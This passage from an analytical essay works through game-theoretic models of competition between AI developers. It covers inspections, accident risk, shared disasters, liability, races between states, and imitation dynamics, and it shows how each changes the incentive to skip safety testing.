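All of these results assume that an uncaught developer takes over the entire market. A case from the robotaxi industry closely resembles this. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, on the grounds that its cars were not safe for public operation and that it had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Joshua Bote, a journalist, told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that analysts saw Waymo, Cruise's main rival in the city, as "now the top dog". A year later, Payne (2024) wrote in *As Cruise reboots, Waymo robotaxis are everywhere in Frisco* that Waymo had quickly taken Cruise's place and dominated the city's robotaxi market.

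Cruise does not match the model exactly, because it left the streets after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, so an accident and its aftermath took the place of detection. The consequences also lasted much longer than one round. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed and growing competition (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). Longer exclusion and fines increase the loss from being caught, so a lower probability of detection is enough to deter a developer.

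The Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 had a very different effect on competitors. Bachmann's *Firms and Collective Reputation* reports that it reduced the annual sales of other German car makers by 34.6%, and that consumers valued their cars at $2,057 less on average.

To see how much this matters, we can change what happens to the uncaught developer in the running example. If the caught developer's customers stop buying altogether, the rival keeps its usual revenue, which is 1.6 if it was careful and 2 if it was also careless. If the scandal spreads as it did among German car makers, the rival loses 34.6% of that revenue.

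| When one developer is caught | SAFE is the best reply to UNSAFE above | SAFE is the best reply to SAFE above | Mutual SAFE pays more than mutual UNSAFE above |
|---|---|---|---|
| its rival takes the whole market | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| its rival keeps its usual revenue | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| its rival loses 34.6% of its usual revenue | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The middle threshold stays the same because a careful rival never loses customers by being caught. The other two swap order. If the customers of a caught developer stop buying, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 0.50 and 0.58. At p = 0.55, a developer earns 1.08 for cutting corners alone, 1 if both test, 0.90 if neither does and 0.60 for testing alone.

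When the chance of being caught is between 0.58 and 0.70, the developers are in a coordination game, in which a developer tests if it expects its rival to test. If scandals spread, the upper limit of this range rises to 0.94. Trust between developers matters a great deal in the coordination game, whereas in the chicken game a developer that was sure its rival would be cautious would skip its own tests.

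So the effect of an inspectorate depends partly on whom customers blame. If they see an untested AI product as one company's failing, its careful competitors profit and have reason to publicize their own tests. But careful companies suffer too if customers see the product as typical of AI, and they may then prefer less scrutiny. The Volkswagen estimate covers only manufacturers that shared a national reputation with Volkswagen, so a competitor that customers regard as different might still gain.

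### Developers caught together

Both developers may also be caught at once, for instance if a regulator investigates the whole industry. The payoff from mutual UNSAFE is then (1 − p)b/2 instead of (1 − p²)b/2, because neither developer can profit from the other being caught. Cimpeanu and colleagues give (1 − p)b/2 in their payoff matrix but derive (1 − p²)b/2 in the explanation below it.

With joint investigations, SAFE becomes the best reply to UNSAFE at p = 0.32 instead of 0.43 in the running example, and mutual SAFE has a higher payoff than mutual UNSAFE above 0.50 instead of 0.71. The second threshold stays at 0.58. Joint investigations therefore remove the range in which detection leads both developers to choose SAFE although both would prefer mutual UNSAFE. They also widen the range in which the game is chicken, because a company that tests while its rival does not still takes the whole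 market when the rival is caught.

For races with more than two teams, *To Regulate or Not* assumes joint detection to keep the calculation simple. Suppose five companies share a market of 10, so that each has revenue of 2 if all are careful, as in the running example. If the other four are careless, testing is the better choice once p exceeds about 0.15, because the only careful company would gain all their customers at once if they were caught. If the other four are careful, testing is better only if p exceeds 0.63. Between these values, some companies test and others don't. A modest inspection programme is therefore enough to make a few companies careful, but making all five careful requires a much stricter one.

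A developer that is caught loses its revenue for that round but keeps its progress, so it can still finish the race first. If the final prize is large and close, losing one round's revenue hardly matters. For this reason, the other parameters were enough to explain the results for short races in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), which leaves the detection probability out of that analysis.

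## Accidents: harm to the developer, to the rival and to everyone else

In the payoffs so far, the worst outcome for a developer that skips its tests is being caught. Tests are meant to prevent accidents, which *To Regulate or Not* adds through the setback probability p_r. In the basic version, an accident wipes out the careless developer's own earnings, and nobody else loses anything.

### Accidents that harm only the developer

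In a single round, both UNSAFE payoffs are multiplied by 1 − p_r, while the SAFE payoffs stay the same. If nobody checks for unsafe development (p = 0), the UNSAFE payoff in the running example is 2.4(1 − p_r) against a rival who plays SAFE and 2(1 − p_r) against one who plays UNSAFE.

| p_r | SAFE against SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | UNSAFE against UNSAFE | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
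| 0.40 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.44 | 1.20 | deadlock |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.08 | 0.90 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.70 | coordination game |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.40 | SAFE is dominant |

The game changes at three points:

- Mutual SAFE pays more than mutual UNSAFE when 1 > 2(1 − p_r), so when p_r is above 0.50. In symbols, this point is 2c/b.
- SAFE is the best reply to SAFE when 1 > 2.4(1 − p_r), so above 0.58, the same threshold as for detection.
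- SAFE is the best reply to UNSAFE when 0.6 > 2(1 − p_r), so above 0.70, or 2c/b + (s − 1)/(s + 1).

The three points come in this order whenever c is below b/2 and s is above 1. Detection produces a prisoner's dilemma only if c is very small, but a rising accident risk always produces one as the game moves from deadlock to careful development.

Lowering the cost of safety, c, from 1 to 0.1 changes the three points to 0.05, 0.21 and 0.25. At a 10% risk of an accident, two developers with c = 0.1 would both welcome a rule that required them to test, although neither would test without it. With c = 1, the same risk leaves them in a deadlock, and they would oppose the rule.

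In the original model, p_r covers a whole race, so a risk of 58% is less extreme than it sounds. If accidents struck independently in each round, a risk of about 0.9% per round would give a 58% chance of at least one accident over 100 rounds.

The model also assumes that SAFE work never causes an accident, which is not true of real software. Adding a general risk that careful developers also face would not change the game if the danger of careless work comes on top of it. A general risk of 20% would reduce all four payoffs by a fifth, leaving every comparison between them unchanged.

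But p_r then measures only the danger that testing removes. If tested products fail in 20% of cases and untested ones in 60%, p_r should be 0.5, because skipping the tests halves the chance of avoiding an accident, from 80% to 40%. If the tests miss most faults, p_r is small even for a very dangerous product, and developers have little reason of their own to run the tests.

### Why accidents lead to coordination and detection to chicken

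A developer that cuts corners gains 1.4 − 2.4p_r against a careful rival and 1.4 − 2p_r against a careless one. The second gain is larger, whereas detection makes the first larger. When inspectors catch a careless developer, its rival takes over its customers, and a careful rival gets the full benefit. An accident gives the rival nothing, so only the developer's own revenue matters, and it has more at risk against a careful rival (2.4) than against a careless one (2). Each developer therefore has more reason to cut corners if the other does, which makes the middle range of p_r a coordination game.

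At p_r = 0.6, for example, SAFE earns 1 and UNSAFE earns 0.96 if the rival plays SAFE, but SAFE earns 0.6 and UNSAFE earns 0.8 if the rival plays UNSAFE. SAFE is therefore the better choice only if the developer is more than 83% sure that its rival will also play SAFE. *To Regulate or Not* gives a formula for the risk above which SAFE earns more against a rival equally likely to play either strategy. In the running example, this risk is about 0.64.

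The two games differ because of where the customers go, not because one starts with an inspection and the other with an accident. If a caught developer's customers stop buying instead of switching to the rival, detection has the same three thresholds as accidents do here. An accident can also benefit a competitor, as Cruise's benefited Waymo, and the detection payoffs fit that case better.

Competitors may also learn from each other's accidents. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may release AI products too early in order to be first, but may also wait and let a rival experiment. Premature release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. The payoff matrix doesn't capture the incentive to wait for a rival's results, because developers in the game learn nothing by waiting.

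Accidents and detection reinforce each other. In the running example, neither a detection probability of 0.2 nor a setback probability of 0.5 has any effect on its own, but together they make SAFE dominant. Cutting corners then yields a payoff of 0.96 against either kind of rival, while testing yields 1 against a careful rival and 1.08 against a careless one. Inspections may therefore change developers' choices when products are risky, even if they seem to have no effect when products are harmless.

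### Disasters that harm both developers

A faulty AI product can also hurt a competitor that had nothing to do with it, for instance by damaging systems that both companies rely on. Suppose each UNSAFE developer causes a disaster with probability 0.2, independently of the other, and a disaster costs each developer L. A second disaster in the same round does no further damage. If both cut corners, the chance of a disaster is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The payoffs are:

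- SAFE against SAFE: 1
- SAFE against UNSAFE: 0.6 − 0.2L
- UNSAFE against SAFE: 2.4 − 0.2L
- UNSAFE against UNSAFE: 2 − 0.36L

Mutual SAFE gives a higher payoff than mutual UNSAFE if 0.36L is above 1, which means L is above about 2.8. Against a SAFE rival, a developer that cuts corners gains 1.4 but adds 0.2L to its expected loss, so SAFE is the best reply only if L is above 7. Against an UNSAFE rival, cutting corners adds only 0.16 to the chance of a disaster, because the rival may cause one anyway, so SAFE is the best reply only if L is above 1.4/0.16 = 8.75. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when L is between 2.8 and 7, and a coordination game when L is between 7 and 8.75. Above 8.75, SAFE is dominant.

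To isolate the effect of sharing the harm, suppose that only the developer that causes the disaster loses L. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when L is between 5 and 7, and SAFE is dominant above 7. Sharing the harm therefore lowers the loss at which the developers have a common interest in safety from 5 to 2.8. But it doesn't lower the loss at which either developer has a reason to test, and against a careless rival it raises that loss from 7 to 8.75.

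This last effect is very large when disaster is likely. If each careless developer causes one with probability 0.9, SAFE is the best reply to SAFE when L is above 1.6, but the best reply to UNSAFE only when L is above 15.6. A developer whose rival is already cutting corners adds little to the chance of disaster by doing the same, so it may as well skip testing. If the probability is only 0.01, the two thresholds are 140 and 141, and the game is a coordination game only in the narrow range between them.

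Developers may also differ in how much a disaster would hurt them. Suppose it would reduce one developer's payoff by 8 and the other's by 5. The first would test if the second did, but the second cuts corners whatever the first does, so the first does better by cutting corners too. Their payoffs are then −0.88 and 0.20, although each would get 1 if both tested. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for players choosing how tightly to restrict a risky technology they will use against each other. In every equilibrium where no player randomises, they all choose the same level of restriction, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can be equilibria.

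*To Regulate or Not* instead assumes that when a careless developer has an accident, its SAFE rival loses a fraction γ of its own payoff. In the running example, a SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one then gets 0.6(1 − γp_r), and the other three payoffs don't change. If γ is 1, SAFE is never the best reply to UNSAFE, because 0.6(1 − p_r) is always less than 2(1 − p_r). The risk at which SAFE becomes risk-dominant also rises, from 0.64 to 0.74. In simulations of long races, UNSAFE accordingly became more common as γ rose. Han and colleagues conclude that shared risk improves social welfare in long races and reduces the need for regulation.

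This odd result arises because, in the paper's payoffs, a developer's accident hurts a careful rival but not a careless one. Sharing the harm therefore lowers the payoff from being careful against a careless rival. If an accident instead hurt both kinds of rival in the same proportion, mutual UNSAFE would bring 2(1 − p_r)(1 − γp_r). The factor 1 − γp_r would then appear in both payoffs against a careless rival and cancel out, so SAFE would be the best reply to UNSAFE at any risk above 0.70, however much of the harm is shared. With γ = 1, the developers would prefer mutual SAFE at any risk above 0.29, compared with 0.50 under the original payoffs. This makes the case for less regulation much weaker.

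### Harm to people outside the market

Most of the people an AI accident could hurt are not developers. A developer gains 1.4 by skipping its tests, but this raises the two companies' combined earnings only by the saved cost of safety, c = 1. Suppose each careless developer causes an expected harm of H per round to outsiders. The tests are then worth their cost to society as a whole if H is above 1, but the developer's gain from skipping them doesn't depend on H.

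One remedy is to make developers pay for the harm they do. Damages of H lower both UNSAFE payoffs by H, and SAFE becomes dominant when H is above 1.4. When H is between 1 and 1.4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer still cuts corners even though it compensates its victims in full, because it doesn't compensate the rival whose customers it takes. This range widens as the speed advantage grows. At s = 3, a developer takes revenue of 1 from its rival, so full compensation doesn't deter it until H reaches 2.

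On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any benefit customers get from speed. If getting products earlier is worth d to them beyond what they pay, the tests are worthwhile only when H is above c + d. For a tool that diagnoses cancer, d might be large.

A company also can't pay more than it has. If an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would do damage of 1,000, the expected harm is 100, far more than the tests cost. But if the damages bankrupt the developer, it loses only its earnings, which is the same as a setback with p_r = 0.1. UNSAFE then still earns the developer 2.16 against a careful rival, compared with 1 for SAFE.

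*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability can deter a company from releasing a system that might end humanity, even though no court would remain to award damages. The same fault, a system with goals its developers did not intend, could also cause a disaster that people survive. A developer that can't tell in advance which outcome to expect has to consider the damages it would owe if people survived. This argument may well hold for companies with a lot to lose, but much less so for a start-up whose assets would cover only a tiny part of the damage.

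### Why companies may race at a loss

Developers may race even when a disaster would ruin them too. In the shared-harm example with L = 6, UNSAFE is still dominant, and if both developers play it, each earns 2 − 0.36 × 6 = −0.16 on average. A developer that closed down would do worse, because it would still lose 1.2 on average through its rival's carelessness. When L is between 5.6 and 7, both developers therefore race even though each can expect to lose by it.

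Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same behaviour in a richer model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or surpass people in a wide range of mental tasks. Firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told the policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls such conditions the "suicide region".

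In the matrix, safety costs money. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it uses up resources that a firm could have spent on speed, so the firm's budget matters. Richer firms always reach AGI sooner, but their wealth can make doom more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Dividing the same industry resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and so raises the risk.

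In the shared-harm example, a binding rule raises both developers' payoffs when L is above 2.8, but until L reaches 7, each developer does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. A company in that range can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still cut corners until there is one. This may help to explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the race.

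### Ignoring others' losses and chasing the prize

The developers are careless in that range because cutting corners wins customers from the rival and because each ignores what a disaster would cost the other. If a developer gained no customers by cutting corners, it would save only 1, and SAFE would be the best reply to SAFE above L = 5 instead of 7. If it still gained customers but counted its rival's losses from a disaster as its own, the threshold would be 3.5. With both changes, the threshold would be 2.5.

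Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes a similar comparison for three AI labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research that makes its systems more capable. This research lets the lab finish sooner, which improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

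The condition for racing concerns one more month of delay. With N labs, a lab accepts the month only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is N times r because a lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With Gan's numbers, the sum is 8.3% per month. Under a shared rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would accept a month's delay for any reduction in risk above r, which is 0.25%.

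| | Running example: SAFE is the best reply to SAFE above L = | Gan's model: probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both motives present | 7 | 75% |
| No reward for being faster than rivals | 5 | 12% |
| Each counts the whole danger it creates | 3.5 | 33% |
| Neither motive present | 2.5 | 6% |

The prize matters more in Gan's model, and the neglect of others' losses matters more in the running example. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, and this choice largely determines how much the prize matters. The 75% figure at full speed is also an input, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With 25% instead, the contest explains 44% of the difference between racing and a common rule, down from 65%, averaged over both orders of removing the motives.

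Gan's labs can reduce risk only by slowing down, because their safety research stays at 5% of computing power. They also earn no revenue along the way, whereas the payoffs in the bare matrix consist entirely of round-by-round sales.

The models differ on whether one careful company would influence the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and they speed up if it is worth less. In the shared-harm example, a commitment to SAFE changes the rival's choice only if L is between 7 and 8.75. If L is lower, the rival cuts corners anyway and gains a larger share of the market.

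### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Countries have different stakes from companies. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant domains. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by C. The probability of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure the researchers base on surveys of experts, and zero if the winner paused.

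If two equally capable states compete and the loser gets nothing, the formulas from Roussel and colleagues imply that pausing is the best reply to a pause when C is above 1.6, and the best reply to racing when C is above 8.9. These thresholds depend on how uncertain the outcome is, and the values here use the lower of the two uncertainty levels the paper illustrates. Between the thresholds, the states are in a coordination game, which the paper calls the world of Trust. The range is wide because a state that pauses alone has only an 18% chance of winning.

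If C is below 1.6, both states race, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It is never a deadlock, because a joint pause leaves each state's chance of winning at 50% and removes the danger. In the AI race matrix, by contrast, joint safety lowers each developer's payoff by c.

Now suppose the two states are unequal, and the stronger one would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. Once C is above 1.4, the stronger state does better by pausing even if the other races. But the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. A strong, cautious country may therefore not be able to get a weaker rival to pause by pausing first.

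The analysis so far assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that if a loser's system can also cause one, mutual pausing is the only equilibrium under a wider range of conditions. Racing is then dangerous even for a state that finishes second.

### What rivals know about each other

The assumption that only the winner matters goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1,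 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose full safety when μ is at least en. Otherwise, they choose a safety level of μ/(en). More teams and more enmity therefore increase the danger, while a large μ reduces it, because cutting corners then adds little to a team's chances. Knowledge makes things worse. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

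| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader can cut its safety just far enough that no rival can overtake it. When enmity (e) is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. This knowledge is generally more dangerous than teams knowing only their own capability, but it is safer when both enmity and μ are low.

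Unlike the two developers in the matrix, these teams can choose any degree of safety. The only drawback of safety is that it slows them down, and they earn nothing before the finish. A disaster is also never worse for them than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues drop this restriction by allowing C to exceed the value of winning.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that AI companies should be open about their progress. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while the level of capability that safety research can handle rises at a fixed speed g. Racing means advancing at speed 1, which is faster than g. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

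Let λ be the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would hurt two racing firms as much as the rising risk they face. There are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain a joint pace that keeps to the safe level.
- If λ is between this value and (1 − g)α, both racing and safe pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is higher still, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

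The first cutoff is the extra profit growth when both firms race, and the second is the extra growth from one firm's own speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In the matrix's terms, the cases correspond to a deadlock, a coordination game and careful development. The prisoner's dilemma has no separate range, because each firm can see what the other does and respond.

Secrecy is harmful here because a firm that hides its progress until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal work could shorten it.

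Gan also considers labs that publish their capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow down to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read what they did publish.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot revise it, so they can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use what they know to respond if a rival speeds up. This is more realistic for companies that release new models every few months, which strengthens the case for openness.

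## Many rounds and a final prize: retaliation, imitation and the length of the race

A developer can respond to a rival only if the two meet more than once. In the full model of *To Regulate or Not*, two developers meet round after round until one completes the race and collects the prize B. In *Evolutionary game theory*, the race continues after each round with a fixed probability ω, so it lasts W = 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average. If ω = 0.99, the average is 100 rounds. Neither developer knows which round will be the last. A known last round would weaken any threat to retaliate, because there would be no later round in which to carry it out.

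Each developer sticks to one of three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe make the same choice every round, whatever the rival does. Conditionally Safe starts with SAFE and then copies the rival's last move, so it retaliates only against a rival that chose UNSAFE. Han and colleagues included it because strategies of this kind are good at sustaining cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

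### What each strategy earns per round

The running example now has a prize of B = 10,000, a race length of W = 100 and a detection probability of p = 0.5. Let π_SU be the one-round payoff from playing SAFE against UNSAFE, and likewise for the other three pairs. At p = 0.5, the payoffs are π_SS = 1, π_SU = 1.8, π_US = 1.2 and π_UU = 1.5. The table gives each row strategy's average payoff per round over the whole race, including the prize.

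| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 51 | 1.8 | 51 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 151.2(1 − p_r) | 76.5(1 − p_r) | 151.5(1 − p_r) |
| **Conditionally Safe** | 51 | 1.5 | 51 |

- **Two developers that start SAFE** never see an UNSAFE move, so both stay careful. They finish together after W rounds and split the prize. Each earns B/(2W) + π_SS = 50 + 1.
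- **Always Safe against Always Unsafe** loses the race and gets only its sales, π_SU = 1.8.
- **Always Unsafe against Always Safe** wins the whole prize after W/s rounds, or about 67. Spread over those rounds, the prize is worth sB/W = 150 per round. Sales add π_US = 1.2, and an accident wipes out everything with probability p_r.
- **Always Unsafe against itself** also finishes after 67 rounds but splits the prize, which gives (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + π_UU) = (1 − p_r)(75 + 1.5).
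- **Conditionally Safe against Always Unsafe** earns π_SU in the opening round and π_UU in all later ones, an average of (s/W)[π_SU + (W/s − 1)π_UU], or about 1.5. It gets no share of the prize.
- **Always Unsafe against Conditionally Safe** wins the prize and has sales of π_US once and π_UU afterwards, for a total of 151.5(1 − p_r).

The prize makes up at least 98% of every payoff that includes it, so retaliation barely changes what a careless developer earns. In this example, retaliation even raises the payoff of Always Unsafe slightly, from 151.2 to 151.5 before accounting for accidents.

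A Conditionally Safe developer falls half a step behind in the opening round. From the second round on it copies its rival and moves just as fast, so it loses the race by that half step and gets none of the prize. If such a narrow finish counted as a tie, both developers would earn 76.5(1 − p_r), and an early lead would be worth almost nothing. Retaliation thus fails in short races because of the rule that the winner takes everything, however small its lead.

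### The game at four levels of accident risk

Leaving out Conditionally Safe for the moment, we can read the game from the same four comparisons as before.

| p_r | SAFE against SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | UNSAFE against UNSAFE | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 1.8 | 121.0 | 61.2 | deadlock |
| 0.6 | 51 | 1.8 | 60.5 | 30.6 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.7 | 51 | 1.8 | 45.4 | 23.0 | coordination game |
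| 0.9 | 51 | 1.8 | 15.1 | 7.7 | coordination game |

The prize turns the game into a deadlock. Without it, SAFE would be the dominant choice in all four rows. At p_r = 0.2, for example, SAFE would earn 1 against a careful rival and 1.8 against a careless one, while cutting corners would earn 0.96 and 1.2.

With the prize, SAFE is almost never the best reply to UNSAFE. A careful developer cannot win against a careless rival, so it does better to play UNSAFE too, for a chance at half of the prize. SAFE is the better reply only when an accident is nearly certain (p_r above 0.976), because the 1.8 from sales alone is then worth more than a chance at a share of the prize.

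At p_r = 0.7 and 0.9, the developers may both be careful or both be careless. Han and colleagues look at how strategies spread in a population to find out which outcome is more likely.

### Imitation and risk dominance

They imagine 100 developers that race against each other in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff, f_own, with that of another, f_other, and copies the other's strategy with probability

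1/(1 + e^(−β(f_other − f_own)))

This is the Fermi rule, named after a formula in physics. The number β measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. At β = 0, the developer imitates with probability one half regardless of payoffs, and at very high values it always copies whoever earns more. Most of the simulations use β = 0.1.

Suppose that half of the developers are Always Safe, half are Always Unsafe, and p_r is 0.6. A careful developer earns 51 half of the time and 1.8 otherwise, an average of 26.4. A careless one averages 45.5. A careful developer that compares itself with a careless one switches strategy with a probability of 87%, while a careless one that compares itself with a careful one switches with a probability of 13%. If the race were so long that the prize hardly mattered, the careful developer would earn more, but only by about 0.9, and the careless one would switch with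 a probability of just 52%. The same β therefore produces strong selection in short races and weak selection in long ones.

Developers also try out a different strategy at random now and then. The analysis assumes that they do so rarely, so that a new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. What matters then is whether one Always Safe developer is more likely to convert a careless population than one Always Unsafe developer is to convert a careful one. On its way from one user to 100, a strategy passes through every possible mixture, and over all of these mixtures its opponents are, on average, half of each kind. In a large population, the strategy that earns more against such opponents has the advantage. This is risk dominance, and it favours SAFE if

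SAFE against SAFE + SAFE against UNSAFE > UNSAFE against SAFE + UNSAFE against UNSAFE

At p_r = 0.7, the sums are 52.8 and 68.3, so UNSAFE is risk-dominant, even though a careful population is in equilibrium. Careful developers earn more than careless ones only when they make up more than 79% of the population. At p_r = 0.9, the sums are 52.8 and 22.8, and careful developers earn more once they make up more than about 14% of the population.

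Imitation of this kind requires much less calculation than finding a Nash equilibrium, but developers must be able to see each other's earnings and strategies. It also assumes that a company notices its competitors' average results over many races, and a race that happens only once provides no such averages.

### Three thresholds for short races

*To Regulate or Not* calls a race early when the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the round benefit b. In the example, B/W is 100 and b is 4. We can then ignore sales and express all payoffs as multiples of B/(2W), which leaves 1 for mutual SAFE, 0 for SAFE against UNSAFE, 2s(1 − p_r) for UNSAFE against SAFE and s(1 − p_r) for mutual UNSAFE. Three comparisons follow:

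- Mutual SAFE pays more than mutual UNSAFE if 1 > s(1 − p_r), so if p_r > 1 − 1/s.
- Mutual SAFE is an equilibrium if 1 > 2s(1 − p_r), so if p_r > 1 − 1/(2s).
- Imitation favours SAFE if 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), so if p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

| Speed advantage s | Mutual SAFE pays more above | Mutual SAFE is an equilibrium above | Imitation favours SAFE above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
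| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

With sales included, the exact values in the example are 0.33, 0.66 and 0.77, so the approximation is good.

Han and colleagues use the lowest and highest thresholds to divide races into three zones. When s = 1.5, a race with p_r below 0.33 is in the **innovation zone**, where developers cut corners and earn more than if they were all careful. A race with p_r above 0.78 is in the **compliance zone**, where SAFE yields a higher payoff and spreads by itself. Races between these values are in the **dilemma zone**, where developers would earn more if all were careful, but imitation leads them to UNSAFE. The researchers argue that regulation should enforce safety only in the dilemma zone, because it would destroy the gains from speed in the innovation zone and change nothing in the compliance zone.

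The middle threshold, p_r = 0.67, which the zones leave out, affects how long a safety rule has to last. When p_r is between 0.33 and 0.67, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so each developer gains by cutting corners as soon as the rule lapses. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a temporary rule may be enough. At p_r = 0.7, if the rule gets more than four in five developers to work carefully, careful work has the higher payoff and can survive without the rule, at least until enough developers happen to try UNSAFE at the same time.

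A higher speed advantage s raises all three thresholds but narrows the dilemma zone, whose width is 2/(3s). The zone covers 61 percentage points at s = 1.1 and only 22 at s = 3. It narrows because the innovation zone grows, since the prize comes sooner when both players choose UNSAFE. The narrowing therefore doesn't mean that fast, careless development needs less supervision.

### Why inspections lose their effect

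None of the three formulas contains the detection probability p, because a caught developer loses only that round's revenue, not the prize. An Always Unsafe developer caught in every one of its 67 rounds loses 160 in sales but still collects the prize of 10,000. Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the accident risk at which imitation favours SAFE only from 0.78 to 0.76.

The supplement to *To Regulate or Not* shows that losing customers for several rounds after each discovery also makes no difference. Inspections could still work in a short race if a developer caught cutting corners could lose the prize or its lead. Sharing the harm from accidents has equally little effect, because with the payoffs used there, it lowers only the payoff of 1.8 that a careful developer earns against a careless one.

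Inspections matter more when the prize adds less to each round. The next table compares Always Safe with Always Unsafe as the race gets longer and the prize stays at 10,000.

| Race length W | Prize per round | p = 0: mutual SAFE pays more above | p = 0: imitation favours SAFE above | p = 0.5: mutual SAFE pays more above | p = 0.5: imitation favours SAFE above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
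| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.33 | any risk |

If nobody checks, some dilemma zone remains however long the race is. If the chance of discovery is 50% per round, the zone shrinks as the race gets longer and disappears at 10,000 rounds. In still longer races a gap opens on the other side, in which imitation favours SAFE although the developers would earn more from mutual UNSAFE. (The 0.33 in the fifth column stays constant only because π_SS/π_UU happens to equal 1/s at p = 0.5.)

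### Long races and the value of retaliation

When the race is very long, the prize becomes negligible and the payoffs are those of a single round, with an accident risk for UNSAFE developers. Whether mutual SAFE gives a higher payoff than mutual UNSAFE no longer depends on the speed advantage, but it does depend on p. Conditionally Safe also becomes useful, because a developer that misses the prize by half a step loses almost nothing.

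| Detection probability p | Mutual SAFE pays more above p_r = | Imitation favours Always Safe over Always Unsafe above p_r = | Imitation favours Conditionally Safe over Always Unsafe above p_r = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
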